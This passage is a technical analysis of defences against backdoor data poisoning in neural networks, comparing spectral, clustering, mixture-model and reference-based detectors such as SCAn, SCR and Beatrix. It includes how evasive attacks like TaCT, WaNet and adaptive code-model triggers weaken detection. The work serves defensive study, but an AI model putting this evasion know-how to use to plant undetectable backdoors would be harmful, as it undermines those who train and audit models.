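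The two tests that need less computation were less reliable. One treats a cluster as poisoned if it is smaller than the largest share of a class that an attacker could plausibly poison. But one poisoned class of warning signs split 29% to 71%, almost the same as the 30% to 70% split in some clean classes. The other test uses the silhouette score, which measures how much closer points lie to their own cluster than to the other one, with a maximum of 1. Scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned classes and from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean ones. Chen and colleagues write that every class scored higher with poison than without, but their table gives 0.09 in both cases for the warning signs.

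### When 2-means finds the poison

The 2-means objective is to minimize the variance within the two clusters, which is equivalent to maximizing the variance between them. A split into shares p and 1 − p, with means a distance m apart, explains p(1 − p)m² of the variance. Separating the clean and poisoned components therefore explains the between-component variance, ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖².

The main rival is a cut through the middle of the class, across its longest axis. Let λ₁ be the variance along that axis, and suppose the data are Gaussian along it. On average, a Gaussian point lies √(2/π) standard deviations from the centre, where π is the ordinary constant 3.14. The two halves therefore have means at ±√(2λ₁/π), and the cut explains

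¼ × (2√(2λ₁/π))² = (2/π)λ₁ ≈ 0.64λ₁.

So 2-means prefers the poisoned split when

ε(1−ε)‖Δ‖² > (2/π)λ₁.

| Mixture share ε | ε(1−ε) | Shortest shift that 2-means prefers |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 1.6√λ₁ |
| 1/3 | 0.22 | 1.7√λ₁ |
| 1/11 | 0.083 | 2.8√λ₁ |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 8.0√λ₁ |

A modest shift is enough when the poisoned share is large, but at 1% the shift must be eight standard deviations along the class's longest axis. Such a small cluster explains little variance unless it is very far away.

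The derivation assumes unlimited data, components that don't overlap, and a shift perpendicular to the longest axis. It also assumes that k-means finds the best split, but it can settle on a worse one depending on where the centres start. If the clean class has natural subgroups, a cut between them can explain up to λ₁ of the variance, which makes the poison harder to find.

In the bird network from 2018, separating the poisoned images from the clean ones explains a variance of 384, compared with about 181 for a cut through the middle of the clean birds. For the cats, the figures are 539 and 132. By this criterion, 2-means should find the poison in both networks. If the bird shift stayed the same length, 2-means would start to miss the poison below about 210 poisoned images, close to the 230 calculated earlier for the top singular vector.

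Hayase and colleagues found that 2-means failed on most of their pixel attacks on the deer class, even though an oracle always chose the cluster with the larger share of poison. To remove the same number of images as the other methods, they ran the clustering repeatedly, drawing one image at random from the chosen cluster each time, until they had 1.5 times as many images as the attacker had inserted.

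The table compares the number of poisoned images that Hayase and colleagues removed with the number they would have removed if 2-means had split the class into equal halves, with all the poison in one half.

| Poisoned images | One pixel | Two pixels | Three pixels | Expected from an equal cut | Expected from random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 375 | 186 | 204 | 136 | 68 |
| 250 | 54 | 35 | 35 | 36 | 18 |
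| 125 | 11 | 6 | 4 | 9 | 5 |

With 250 or fewer poisoned images, the results are mostly close to those of an equal cut. This suggests that 2-means put the poisoned images in one cluster but left about half of the clean deer images with them. Only the result for the one-pixel attack with 500 poisoned images is far above that level, and the 125 poisoned images that remained were still enough to restore the backdoor, which succeeded 82.0% of the time after retraining.

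The pattern fits the criterion, which requires a shift of 2.8√λ₁ with 500 poisoned images, 3.7√λ₁ with 250 and 5.2√λ₁ with 125. Hayase and colleagues don't report ‖Δ‖ or λ₁ for these networks, so this isn't a direct test. They find that the separating direction often has low variance, the condition in which the rival cut has the greatest advantage. The same procedure removed all the poison in their label-consistent attacks with 500 images, so 2-means can succeed on CIFAR-10 when the shift is large enough.

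Their choice of dimension reduction may also have made 2-means perform worse. They used principal components, which keep the directions in which the class varies most. Standard ICA algorithms first whiten the data with the covariance of the whole class, which makes the variance equal in every direction. A cut through the middle then explains 2/π (about 64%) of the variance along any Gaussian direction. The split between poisoned and clean inputs explains more if the mean shift accounts for more than 64% of the variance along its own whitened direction. At ε = 1/11, with equal covariances, this requires a Mahalanobis distance M of about 4.6, however elongated the class is. This may be why Chen and colleagues found ICA more effective than principal components.

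Tang and colleagues reimplemented activation clustering with ICA and tested it on conventional attacks on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. At a threshold that detected 99.5% of the poisoned classes, the method produced no false positives. Tang and colleagues used different triggers from Hayase and colleagues, so ICA may not explain the whole difference between their results.

### Fitting the components by likelihood

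A Gaussian mixture model describes each cluster by its share, mean and covariance:

p(x) = (1−ε) N(x; μ_D, Σ_D) + ε N(x; μ_W, Σ_W),

where N(x; μ, Σ) is the Gaussian density with mean μ and covariance Σ. The usual fitting method is expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps. The first uses the current parameters to calculate the probability that each image belongs to the poisoned component:

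γ(x) = ε N(x; μ_W, Σ_W) / p(x).

The second step sets ε to the average of these probabilities and recalculates each component's mean and covariance, weighting each image by its probability of belonging to that component. A round of EM never lowers the likelihood of the data, but the algorithm can stop at a poor solution, as k-means can. 2-means is a limiting case of EM in which both components have equal shares and the same spherical covariance, which shrinks toward zero, so every γ becomes 0 or 1.

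A mixture whose components share a full covariance matrix Σ is not drawn to the longest axis as 2-means is. A single Gaussian already accounts for that axis, so cutting it in half gains nothing. For well-separated components, the average gain in log-likelihood over a single Gaussian is

½ log(1 + ε(1−ε)M²) − H(ε), where H(ε) = −ε log ε − (1−ε) log(1−ε).

Here H(ε) is the penalty for not knowing which component each image came from. The leading variance λ₁ does not appear in the formula. At M = 6 and ε = 1/11, the gain is 0.39 per image, or about 2,100 for 5,500 images.

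Some of the gain from a second component is always spurious, because extra parameters can fit noise. A common correction, the Bayesian information criterion, subtracts ½ log n for each additional parameter. A second mean and a share add d + 1 parameters, for a penalty of about 260 in 60 dimensions and 17,600 in 4,096. In the full feature space, the criterion would therefore favor one component even though the two components are six standard deviations apart. The shared covariance is also hard to estimate in 4,096 dimensions, because it has 8.4 million distinct entries and there are only 5,500 images.

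Separate covariances let the model represent a poisoned component that has collapsed to a tight cluster or spread more widely than the clean one. But they also let a component shrink onto a single image, which sends the likelihood to infinity unless the variances have a lower limit. A heavy-tailed clean class can also fit better as a narrow Gaussian and a wide one with the same centre. The second component then reflects the shape of the class rather than poison.

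Chen and colleagues tried Gaussian mixtures on their data but preferred k-means for its speed and accuracy. The survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) reports that Xiang and colleagues found 2-means could not separate the poisoned images when the trigger was a single pixel on CIFAR-10. They replaced it with a mixture model whose number of components is also estimated. To decide which component is poisoned, they blur its images. Blurring weakens a one-pixel trigger, so the network then assigns most of the poisoned images to their true class.

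Guo and colleagues report true positive rates of 96.2% to 98.9% and true negative rates of 99.6% to 99.8% for this method, and they report that retraining brought attack success close to zero. The blur test depends on a subtle trigger, so these figures aren't evidence that a mixture fit alone can identify poison.

### SCAn and the spread of other classes

In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang and colleagues propose SCAn (statistical contamination analyzer), a detector that estimates one covariance from clean images of all classes because each class alone has too little data. Their model treats a feature vector as the sum of its class's mean, which they call the identity, and a variation that has the same Gaussian distribution in every class. An EM-like procedure alternates between estimating the identities and variations of the clean images and estimating the covariances of both. The defender uses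 the covariance of the variations as Σ.

SCAn then splits each class in the suspect data:

1. Assign the images at random to two groups and estimate their means, μ₁ and μ₂.
2. Compute v = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂), the direction that best separates two Gaussians with covariance Σ.
3. Reassign each image according to its side of the midpoint between the means along v.
4. Repeat from the new groups until the split settles.

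(The paper's inequality for the third step is reversed, but this only swaps the names of the groups.) The rule assigns each image to the nearer mean in Mahalanobis distance, so the procedure is essentially 2-means on data whitened with the clean covariance. The criterion for preferring the poisoned split becomes ε(1−ε)M² > 2/π. At ε = 1/11, M must exceed 2.8, compared with 4.6 when whitening with the covariance of the whole class.

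To decide whether a class is poisoned, SCAn compares two hypotheses, one Gaussian or two with the same covariance. Its statistic J is twice the logarithm of their likelihood ratio:

J = Σᵢ [(squared Mahalanobis distance of image i from the class mean) − (the same distance from its group mean)].

For a class of n images that splits into clean and poisoned groups, J is about nε(1−ε)M². A clean class also has a positive J, because SCAn chooses the groups to make J large. The best cut through a single Gaussian gives a J of about (2/π)n, or 3,200 for 5,000 images, and sampling noise raises it further in high dimensions.

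Tang and colleagues use Wilks' theorem, a classical result on likelihood ratios, for the distribution of J in a clean class. The theorem doesn't cover groups that an algorithm has picked from the same data, but SCAn's detection rule doesn't depend on it. SCAn subtracts the median J over all classes from each class's J, divides by the median absolute deviation (a measure of spread that a few extreme values can't distort) and a constant, and flags the class if the result exceeds e² ≈ 7.4. Multiplying every class's J by the same factor therefore doesn't change the result. The test still needs clean classes to have similar values of J, which is less likely if they differ greatly in size.

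Tang and colleagues developed SCAn alongside TaCT, an attack designed to defeat clustering. TaCT adds cover images, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, so the network has to combine the trigger with the content of the source class. At a threshold that detected 95% of the poisoned classes, activation clustering falsely flagged 77.5% of the clean classes on traffic signs and 21.1% on CIFAR-10. With 1,000 clean images, SCAn's false alarm rates were 0.15% on traffic signs and zero on CIFAR-10.

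Against a single trigger, SCAn worked with a clean set 0.3% the size of the training set, and it tolerated poison in up to 17% of the supposedly clean images. An attacker who targets many classes at once can raise the median and hide some of them. With a clean set 1% the size of the training set, SCAn began to miss poisoned classes at eight triggers, each aimed at a different class. On traffic signs, it needed a clean set 18% the size of the training set to handle 21 target classes out of 43.

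A later test was less favourable. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, ran SCAn on 12 CIFAR-10 attacks, and it failed to identify the target class in seven. The poisoned images made up only 1% or 2% of the training set in all seven, while SCAn succeeded in all four attacks with 5%. In terms of the target class, ε(1−ε) was at most about 0.14 in the failures and at least 0.22 in those four successes, as the criterion would lead one to expect. (It also succeeded in one attack with 1%.)

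One of the failures was a TaCT attack with 1,000 poisoned and 1,500 cover images, the same numbers that Tang and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. But Yang and colleagues supplied only 300 clean images and used a different network, so it's unclear from the comparison which change mattered.

### Residuals against clean references

SCR, Yang and colleagues' method, also begins with clean images, but it uses them to predict each suspect image's features without a trigger. The defender needs 30 clean reference images per class. For each suspect image, SCR finds the weighted average of the feature vectors of references with the same label that is closest to the suspect image's feature vector. The weights must be non-negative and add up to 1, and a penalty discourages putting too much weight on a few references. The residual r is the suspect image's feature vector minus this average.

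A triggered airplane labelled "bird" is therefore compared with a mix of clean birds weighted to approximate it. Because the weights are limited, this weighted average can't leave the region between the references, so if the trigger has moved the airplane out of that region, part of the shift must remain in the residual. With unrestricted weights, the approximation could extrapolate beyond the references and cancel more of the shift.

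Within each class, SCR fits the mixture

p(r) = (1 − ε̂) N(r; 0, I) + ε̂ N(r; u, I),

where ε̂ is the estimated poison share, u is the estimated shift and I is the identity matrix. The clean component is anchored at zero, because a good approximation leaves no systematic residual. For this model, the standard EM updates are short. The probability that image i belongs to the shifted component is

γᵢ = ε̂wᵢ / (1 − ε̂ + ε̂wᵢ), where wᵢ = exp(u·rᵢ − ‖u‖²/2).

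The new ε̂ is the average of the γᵢ, kept within preset limits, and the new u is the average of the residuals weighted by γᵢ. The model has only d + 1 numbers to estimate and no covariance matrix.

The fit assumes, however, that residuals have variance 1 in every direction. If their true spread is much larger, nearly every γᵢ is close to 0 or 1, and the fit behaves like 2-means with one centre fixed at zero. Fixing that centre still helps. Moving the free centre to the poisoned component reduces the average squared distance by ε‖u‖². In a clean Gaussian class, the largest possible reduction is about 0.40λ₁, where λ₁ now refers to the residuals, and it comes from moving the free centre 1.2 standard deviations along the longest axis. At ε = 1/11, the shortest shift that makes the poisoned component the better choice for the free centre therefore falls from 2.8√λ₁ to 2.1√λ₁.

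A clean class still produces some estimated shift, so SCR screens the classes before it removes anything. For each class, it divides the length of u by √d and passes the class to the next stage only if the result exceeds the median over all classes by more than 10 median absolute deviations. In the classes that pass, SCR scores each image by the position of its residual along u.

SCR also uses the references to set the threshold for these scores. It approximates each reference using the others in its class and scores it in the same way. It then calculates the threshold from Student's t distribution, which allows for the small number of references. With 30 references and a nominal false alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is about 2.5 standard deviations above the references' mean score.

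### What SCR finds and what it removes

Yang and colleagues tested 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine each on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, limiting the comparison to attacks that succeeded more than 80% of the time. SCR detected at least 98% of the poisoned images in every case, averaging 99.7%, 99.9% and 99.8% on the three datasets, and flagged no class when there was no poison. SPECTRE averaged 86%, 66% and 66%, even though it was given the target class and the number of poisoned images.

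Several of these attacks change each image differently, including WaNet, SSBA and BAAT, which uses image attributes as its trigger. A single direction per class still found the poison. This supports the recovery half of the mean-shift account, because the poisoned images share an average displacement from the clean references. It gives little evidence about consistency, since u is only an average.

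The reported false positive rates average only 1.96% of all clean training images on CIFAR-10 and 0.43% and 0.23% on the other two datasets, but SCR normally removes images from a single class. If every false positive falls in the target class, SCR discarded about a fifth of that class's clean images on CIFAR-10 and more than two fifths on the other two datasets. For TaCT on CIFAR-10, where the rate was 5.94%, it would have discarded 58%. The TaCT rate on Tiny ImageNet implies about 560 false positives, but the target class has only 500 clean images, so another class must sometimes have passed the screen.

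After retraining, average attack success fell below 1% on all three datasets, and overall accuracy was close to that of a network trained after removing exactly the poisoned images. But accuracy on the target class was lower by 2.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 3.6 on CIFAR-100 and 2.4 on Tiny ImageNet.

The threshold therefore flags far more clean images than its nominal 1% false alarm rate implies. Without class screening, SCR flagged between 47% and 63% of all clean images. Yang and colleagues explain that u adapts to chance patterns in the suspect images that the references don't share, which raises the suspect images' scores relative to the threshold. Their scores would also rise relative to the threshold if the network had trained on the suspect images but not on the references.

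### What the clean references buy

SCR uses the references to identify which component is clean, which the between-component variance can't show. One BadNets attack on Tiny ImageNet mixed about 1,000 triggered images with 500 clean ones. SPECTRE's rates imply that it removed 508 of the poisoned images and nearly all of the clean ones. SCR caught every poisoned image, with a false positive rate that corresponds to about 60 clean images. It also doesn't require the number of poisoned images, because it uses the references to set the threshold.

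Yang and colleagues subtracted the same reference mean from every image in a class, which separated the anchor's contribution from that of the image-by-image approximation.

| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCR | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| Mean of the references | 90.5% | 77.5% | 44.4% |
| Nearest reference | 18.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Score by length of residual | 70.2% | 16.0% | 25.5% |

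The figures are average shares of poisoned images caught. On CIFAR-10, a clean mean and a single shift are enough to catch most of the poisoned images. The image-by-image approximation matters much more on the other datasets, which have more classes and fewer images in each. The 44.4% on Tiny ImageNet is four ninths, which would be the average if the simpler version caught every poisoned image in four attacks and none in the other five. This suggests that it fails at screening the classes rather than at scoring the images. The result in the last row arises because the length of a residual mixes the shift with noise in every other direction.

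The number of reference images needed grows with the number of classes. Thirty per class is 300 images for CIFAR-10, but 3,000 for CIFAR-100 and 6,000 for Tiny ImageNet, which is 6% of the training set size for each of the latter two. Detection was worse with very small reference sets, and the share of poison caught levelled off at about 30 images per class. Class screening also assumes that one target class stands out, and Yang and colleagues leave attacks with several targets to future work.

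## Where one shift is a poor description

SCR detected almost all the poisoned images using a single direction per class, even when the trigger changed from image to image. Other detectors have done much worse against such triggers. A class can also fail to fit the two-component model for reasons unrelated to the trigger.

### When the displacement varies between inputs

Suppose a trigger's displacements have an average squared length of 100, the poisoned samples make up 1/11 of the class, and there is no gap between the source and target classes. The clean variance is 5 along one axis and 1 along every other. If the mean displacement accounts for 90% of the squared length, it adds about 7.4 to the variance along its own direction, and the top singular vector aligns with that direction. If it accounts for only 10%, it adds about 0.8. The other 90% then contributes to the spread of the poisoned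 component. If that part is unrelated to the images' clean features, it adds about 8.2 to the total variance of the class, or only 0.16 per direction when spread evenly over 50 directions. The trigger therefore makes no single direction stand out, although the average squared displacement is still 100.

WaNet, the attack that warps images slightly, may be a case of this kind. Nguyen and Tran (2021) computed the top singular vector for 5,000 clean and 1,172 triggered CIFAR-10 samples and plotted how strongly each sample's features correlated with it. They called the histograms for the two groups "completely inseparable". Rarity can't explain the overlap, because the triggered samples made up 19% of the total, which makes ε(1−ε) almost twice as large as in the running example.

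Nguyen and Tran suggest that older attacks leave a spectral signature because a few backdoor neurons dominate the features, and that WaNet has no such neurons. They cite a pruning test in which removing neurons that were inactive on clean images never both disabled the backdoor and kept clean accuracy high. But the top singular vector doesn't depend on how a shift is divided among neurons. A shift of 10 in one neuron and a shift of 0.5 in each of 400 neurons have the same length and add the same between-component variance. Pruning would easily remove the first but have little effect on the second, yet both would affect the singular vector equally if the clean variance along them were the same. The explanation therefore holds only if WaNet's total shift is also small compared with the leading variances of the class.

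The evidence is a single plot by the attack's designers, with no numerical measure of overlap, from a network whose training the attacker controlled. Other experiments suggest that WaNet's displacements have much in common. In tests by Ahlers and colleagues, subtracting the average displacement at the second block restored almost all of a WaNet network's accuracy on triggered images, though doing so at the last block restored much less. SCR found nearly all of WaNet's poison along a single direction. The trigger may well have produced a shared shift that was too short, or pointed in the wrong direction, for the top singular vector to capture. Measuring Δ and the class's variances in one WaNet network would settle the question.

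Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* that the difference in means becomes less informative when every input has its own trigger. The attacks they consider include the input-aware attack, for which Ahlers and colleagues found that subtracting a single average displacement at the last block worked better than for any other attack. The two findings are compatible despite the apparent conflict, because a consistent displacement can still leave almost no difference in means between the triggered images and the target class.

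In a newer test on models of code, Le and colleagues compared a fixed piece of dead code, dead code generated at random, and "adaptive" triggers that depend on the program around them. If variation between inputs hid the poison, the adaptive trigger should have been the hardest to remove. At 5% poisoning, the best defence settings that discarded 15% of the data left a training set that was 99.67% clean for the adaptive trigger, 99.69% for the random one and 99.83% for the fixed one. These figures imply that the defence removed about 94%, 95% and 97% of the poison, so the adaptive trigger was only slightly harder to remove than the others.

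After retraining, the adaptive attack failed completely. The fixed attack had the least poison left but still succeeded 28% of the time. The adaptive trigger apparently needs more poisoned samples to work, so a low success rate after a defence doesn't prove that the defence found more of the poison.

Le and colleagues also examined which adaptive samples escaped detection, using features from two pretrained code models, CodeT5 and CodeBERT. With CodeT5 at 5% poisoning, the missed programs contained 31 trigger insertions on average and the detected ones 60, as one would expect if each insertion moved the features a little farther. With CodeBERT, the missed programs contained more insertions than the detected ones, 57 versus 49. But the missed programs were also shorter than the detected ones with CodeT5 and longer with CodeBERT, so the effect of the trigger can't be separated from that of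 program length using these averages.

Attacks designed to keep the clean and poisoned features close together weaken all of these methods, because they reduce the signal itself.

### When the groups differ in spread

Two groups can have the same mean and still be easy to tell apart. For example, a class might have two features, with its clean points split equally between (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and its poisoned points split equally between (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups have mean zero, so Δ = 0, and each feature has variance 1 in both groups. Neither feature alone distinguishes the groups, but the product of the two features is 1 for every clean point and −1 for every poisoned one.

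At ε = 1/11, the variance of the class is about 1.8 along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2, which is the top singular vector, and 0.18 along the other diagonal. Every clean point has a score of 2 along the top singular vector and every poisoned point has a score of 0, so removing the highest scorers would discard only clean images and increase the share of poison. Clustering with 2-means also fails, because it separates (1, 1) from (−1, −1) and the poisoned points are equally far from both. The second singular vector, which lies along the other diagonal, separates the clean and poisoned points perfectly.

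Beatrix, the detector that Ma and colleagues propose, uses products of this kind. It takes the activation patterns a₁, …, aₙ that one input produces in a layer, each a list of m numbers, and computes their Gram matrix, which has the entries

Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ aᵢₖaⱼₖ.

Higher-order versions raise the activations to a power p before multiplying them and then take the p-th root of the sum, which gives large activations more weight. Beatrix learns the normal values for each class from a small clean set and flags inputs that deviate from them. Ma and colleagues report an F1 score of 91.1% against triggers that vary with the input, compared with 36.9% for the best earlier method.

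This result doesn't establish that the clean and poisoned means were close. The average product of two activations over a group of inputs equals their covariance plus the product of their means, so a shift in the mean also changes the Gram matrix. Centring each group on its own mean before comparing the matrices would isolate the difference in spread. The one-pixel attack by Hayase and colleagues provides more direct evidence that spread matters. After whitening, a score based on distance in all directions missed far fewer poisoned images than a score based on a single direction.

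Ma and colleagues also tested the Gaussian assumption behind SPECTRE and SCAn. About 60% of features failed a Shapiro–Wilk test for normality at the 95% confidence level, whereas about 5% would fail by chance if all were normal. The test becomes more sensitive as the sample grows, so a high failure rate doesn't measure how far the features depart from a Gaussian. The departure matters for SPECTRE and SCAn but not for the covariance identity or the top singular vector.

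Beatrix also differs in judging each input separately against clean statistics, so it doesn't need a mixture. SCAn's statistic depends on how many triggered images the defender has collected. Ma and colleagues cite an estimate by SCAn's designers that it needs roughly 50 to become reliable. By then, an attacker could have bypassed an authentication system dozens of times.

### When clean data already contain subgroups

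A detector that uses only a class's feature vectors gives the same result for the same vectors, whatever produced them. If 500 of 5,500 clean bird images showed ostriches, and the ostrich features happened to be distributed like those of the triggered airplanes, the class would have the same mean shift, singular values and clusters. Finding two components shows that the class contains two populations, but not whether an attacker added one of them.

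Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, extend this point from features to the images themselves. They pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat images in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to an image from another class then made the trained model more likely to classify it as a cat. Yet each altered training image is a fairly plausible, correctly labelled picture of a cat in a hat.

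An attacker may not need to change the data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball". Khaddaj and colleagues cite earlier work in which antlers had a similar effect for CIFAR-10's deer class. They conclude that no one can distinguish a trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the clean data or the attack.

They support this conclusion with examples rather than a theorem, and it is more convincing for some attacks than for others. A person or a second network can notice that a triggered airplane labelled "bird" has the wrong label. Chen and colleagues relied on such wrong labels when they reclassified suspect clusters with a newly trained network. The cats in hats have no wrong label to notice, and clean reference images would help only if hats were rarer in those images than in the training set.

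Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by what they assume. Spectral signatures, activation clustering and SPECTRE assume that poisoned features are separable from clean ones. Other defences assume that the trigger is small, that training on poisoned samples doesn't improve accuracy on clean ones, or that a model can generalise well using only features that appear in many training examples. Each assumption has exceptions. For example, a hat used as a trigger needn't be small, and many of the features that help a model generalise are rare.

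Their own assumption is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Consider training sets in which k examples have a certain feature, and let g(k) be how strongly the resulting models favour the assigned label, on average, for other examples with that feature. The feature's strength is the gain from one more example:

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

The assumption is that when a chosen fraction of the p poisoned samples is present, the trigger is stronger by some margin than any other feature that appears in p examples.

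The reasoning is that a successful attack must have a low g(0) and a high g(p), so the strength must be high somewhere in between. If some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to remove the attacker's feature instead. The assumption therefore doesn't distinguish planted features from natural ones, so a detector built on it would also remove a natural subgroup if that subgroup had the strongest effect.

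To estimate these strengths, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 CIFAR-10 models for each experiment, usually on random halves of the data. They fitted a linear formula that predicts the output on each example from which training examples were present. They then used the true list of poisoned samples to check whether the trigger's estimated effect was larger on those samples than on clean ones. The AUROC was at least 0.97 in seven of eight attacks.

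In the other attack, with 5% of the data poisoned, the AUROC was only 0.609. Half of the poison was presumably more than enough to implant the backdoor, so one more sample made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. Training the models on 30% of the data raised the AUROC to 0.993. The argument that strength must be high somewhere between 0 and p doesn't guarantee that it is high at the point the defender chooses.

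A real defender doesn't know which samples are poisoned and has to search for a group whose members strongly raise one another's outputs. An exact search is impractical, and an approximate one gave AUROCs from 0.744 to 0.955. Khaddaj and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 10% of the data (20% in the difficult case) and retrained. Accuracy on triggered images was then between 83.1% and 85.1% in all eight attacks, and clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

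The top-vector method gave between 71.9% and 85.6% accuracy on triggered images in the four attacks with correct labels, but only 13.3% to 78.2% in the four with false labels. A large ε could explain the lower accuracies without natural subgroups. If the attacker relabels images drawn at random from all ten classes, poisoning 5% of the training set makes ε about 34%. At that share, squared distance from the class mean loses most of its power to separate the components. The method failed almost completely only in the two false-label attacks at 5%, where its accuracies were 13.6% and 13.3%.

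Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, object that an attacker can always look for ways to violate an assumption about attacks. They claim to prove that any effective poisoning is detectable. Their test compares two datasets, each of which defines a region of examples that fit it well. One possible measure of fit is an example's distance from the centre of its class. If the defender sets each region to include a new example from the same source at least 95% of the time, a new example from a source common to both datasets should fall in both regions at least about 90% of the time. A lower rate is a sign that the datasets differ. (Their bound multiplies the two probabilities to get 90.25%, as if the events were independent, although both involve the same new example. Without independence the bound is 90%, so the slip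 hardly matters here.)

The guarantee requires that the data be exchangeable, meaning that reordering the examples doesn't change their joint probability, and that the source was clean at some earlier time. These assumptions are about the clean data rather than the attack, so the result is consistent with the argument by Khaddaj and colleagues. A natural change in the source, such as a new fashion for photographing cats in hats, could presumably also make the two datasets differ.

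### When the signal is not in the first singular vector

Even when the two-component description is accurate, the top singular vector can miss a shift that a score based on several vectors would detect. Suppose a class's clean variance along its j-th axis is 100/j, and a trigger shifts the features along the 30th axis with ‖Δ‖² = 360. At a mixture share of 10%, that axis has the third-largest variance in the class. At 5% it has the fifth-largest, and at 1% the fifteenth-largest.

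At a 1% share, a score based on the first 10 vectors therefore misses the shift, while a score based on 50 includes it. For Gaussian features, the standard deviation of the clean scores is √(2Σλⱼ²), where λⱼ is the variance along the j-th vector. Going from 10 vectors to 50 raises this standard deviation only from about 176 to 180, because the largest variances dominate the sum. The same change raises the average score of the poisoned samples by about 350 more than it raises the average for clean samples.

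The code experiments by Le and colleagues fit this pattern when poison is rare. Their models summarise Python functions, and the attacker gives every poisoned function the same false summary. Summaries have no class labels, so the clean component is presumably the whole dataset, which would make the poisoning rate equal to ε. At 1% poisoning, attack success after the defence averaged 97.8% when the defence used one to three vectors and 10.8% when it used 10 to 50. At 5%, the averages were 75.9% and 82.2%, and at 10% they were 90.1% and 91.7%. Le and colleagues conclude that fewer vectors work better at the higher rates, but those differences are well within their reported 95% confidence intervals. They don't measure the component means or covariances, so the explanation that the shift lay along a lower-ranked vector is an inference.

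Higher poisoning rates were also harder to defend against for a reason unrelated to singular vectors. Each setting discarded 10% or 15% of the data, which is at least ten times the amount of poison at 1% poisoning but at most 1.5 times the amount at 10%. The attack always succeeded even at 1% poisoning, so a defence against 10% had to find more than nine tenths of the poison to get below 1%.

Each cell in the table gives two attack success rates. The first is for the usual settings of 10 vectors and a removal rate of 1.5 times the poisoning rate. The second is the lowest attack success rate among the settings that Le and colleagues tried.

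| Trigger | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dead code | 0%, 0% | 98.3%, 28.1% | 100%, 42.1% |
| Random dead code | 0%, 0% | 100%, 4.3% | 100%, 99.0% |
| Adaptive | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 38.9%, 13.7% |

Le and colleagues don't report how many vectors produced each of these best results, so the table can't show whether different triggers need different numbers of vectors. If they applied the usual rule literally at 5% poisoning, it removed 7.5% of the data, less than any of the alternatives, so some of the improvement may come from removing more data. They count six attacks in which the usual settings fell short, but attack success differs in only five, and the average improvement over those five is 50 percentage points rather than their 41.67.

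Discarding 15% of the data defended better on average than discarding 10%, with attack success rates of 67.3% and 78.4% respectively, although discarding 10% worked better in some cases. The paper's text gives the reduction as 24.45%, but these averages differ by only about 11 points. Discarding 15% had little effect on the quality of the summaries.

Retraining a model for every setting takes a lot of compute, so Le and colleagues also looked for a measure of success that needs less. Across all settings, the purity of the retained data had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the defence's success, compared with 0.31 for the share of poison removed. At 5% poisoning, the reported correlations are 0.57 and −0.05, which is puzzling. When the poisoning rate is fixed, purity depends almost entirely on how much poison the defence removed, so the two measures should rank the settings almost identically.

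A smaller test used a newer language model, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, with 1% of the data poisoned. Switching from the usual settings to settings with 50 vectors reduced attack success from 25% to 12.5% for the adaptive trigger and from 100% to 50% for random dead code. Attack success stayed at 100% for fixed dead code.

The purity figures suggest that the extra vectors found hardly any more poison. For random dead code, the retained data were 99.9568% clean with both settings. In that attack and the adaptive one, the defence had already removed about 96% of the poison with 10 vectors. All the success rates are multiples of one eighth, which suggests that the test included very few triggered programs, so the apparent halving could be due to chance. For the fixed trigger, the defence removed only 91% to 93% of the poison. In the earlier comparison at 5% poisoning, the fixed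 trigger had been the easiest of the three to find, so using the same trigger every time doesn't reliably make the poison easier to detect.
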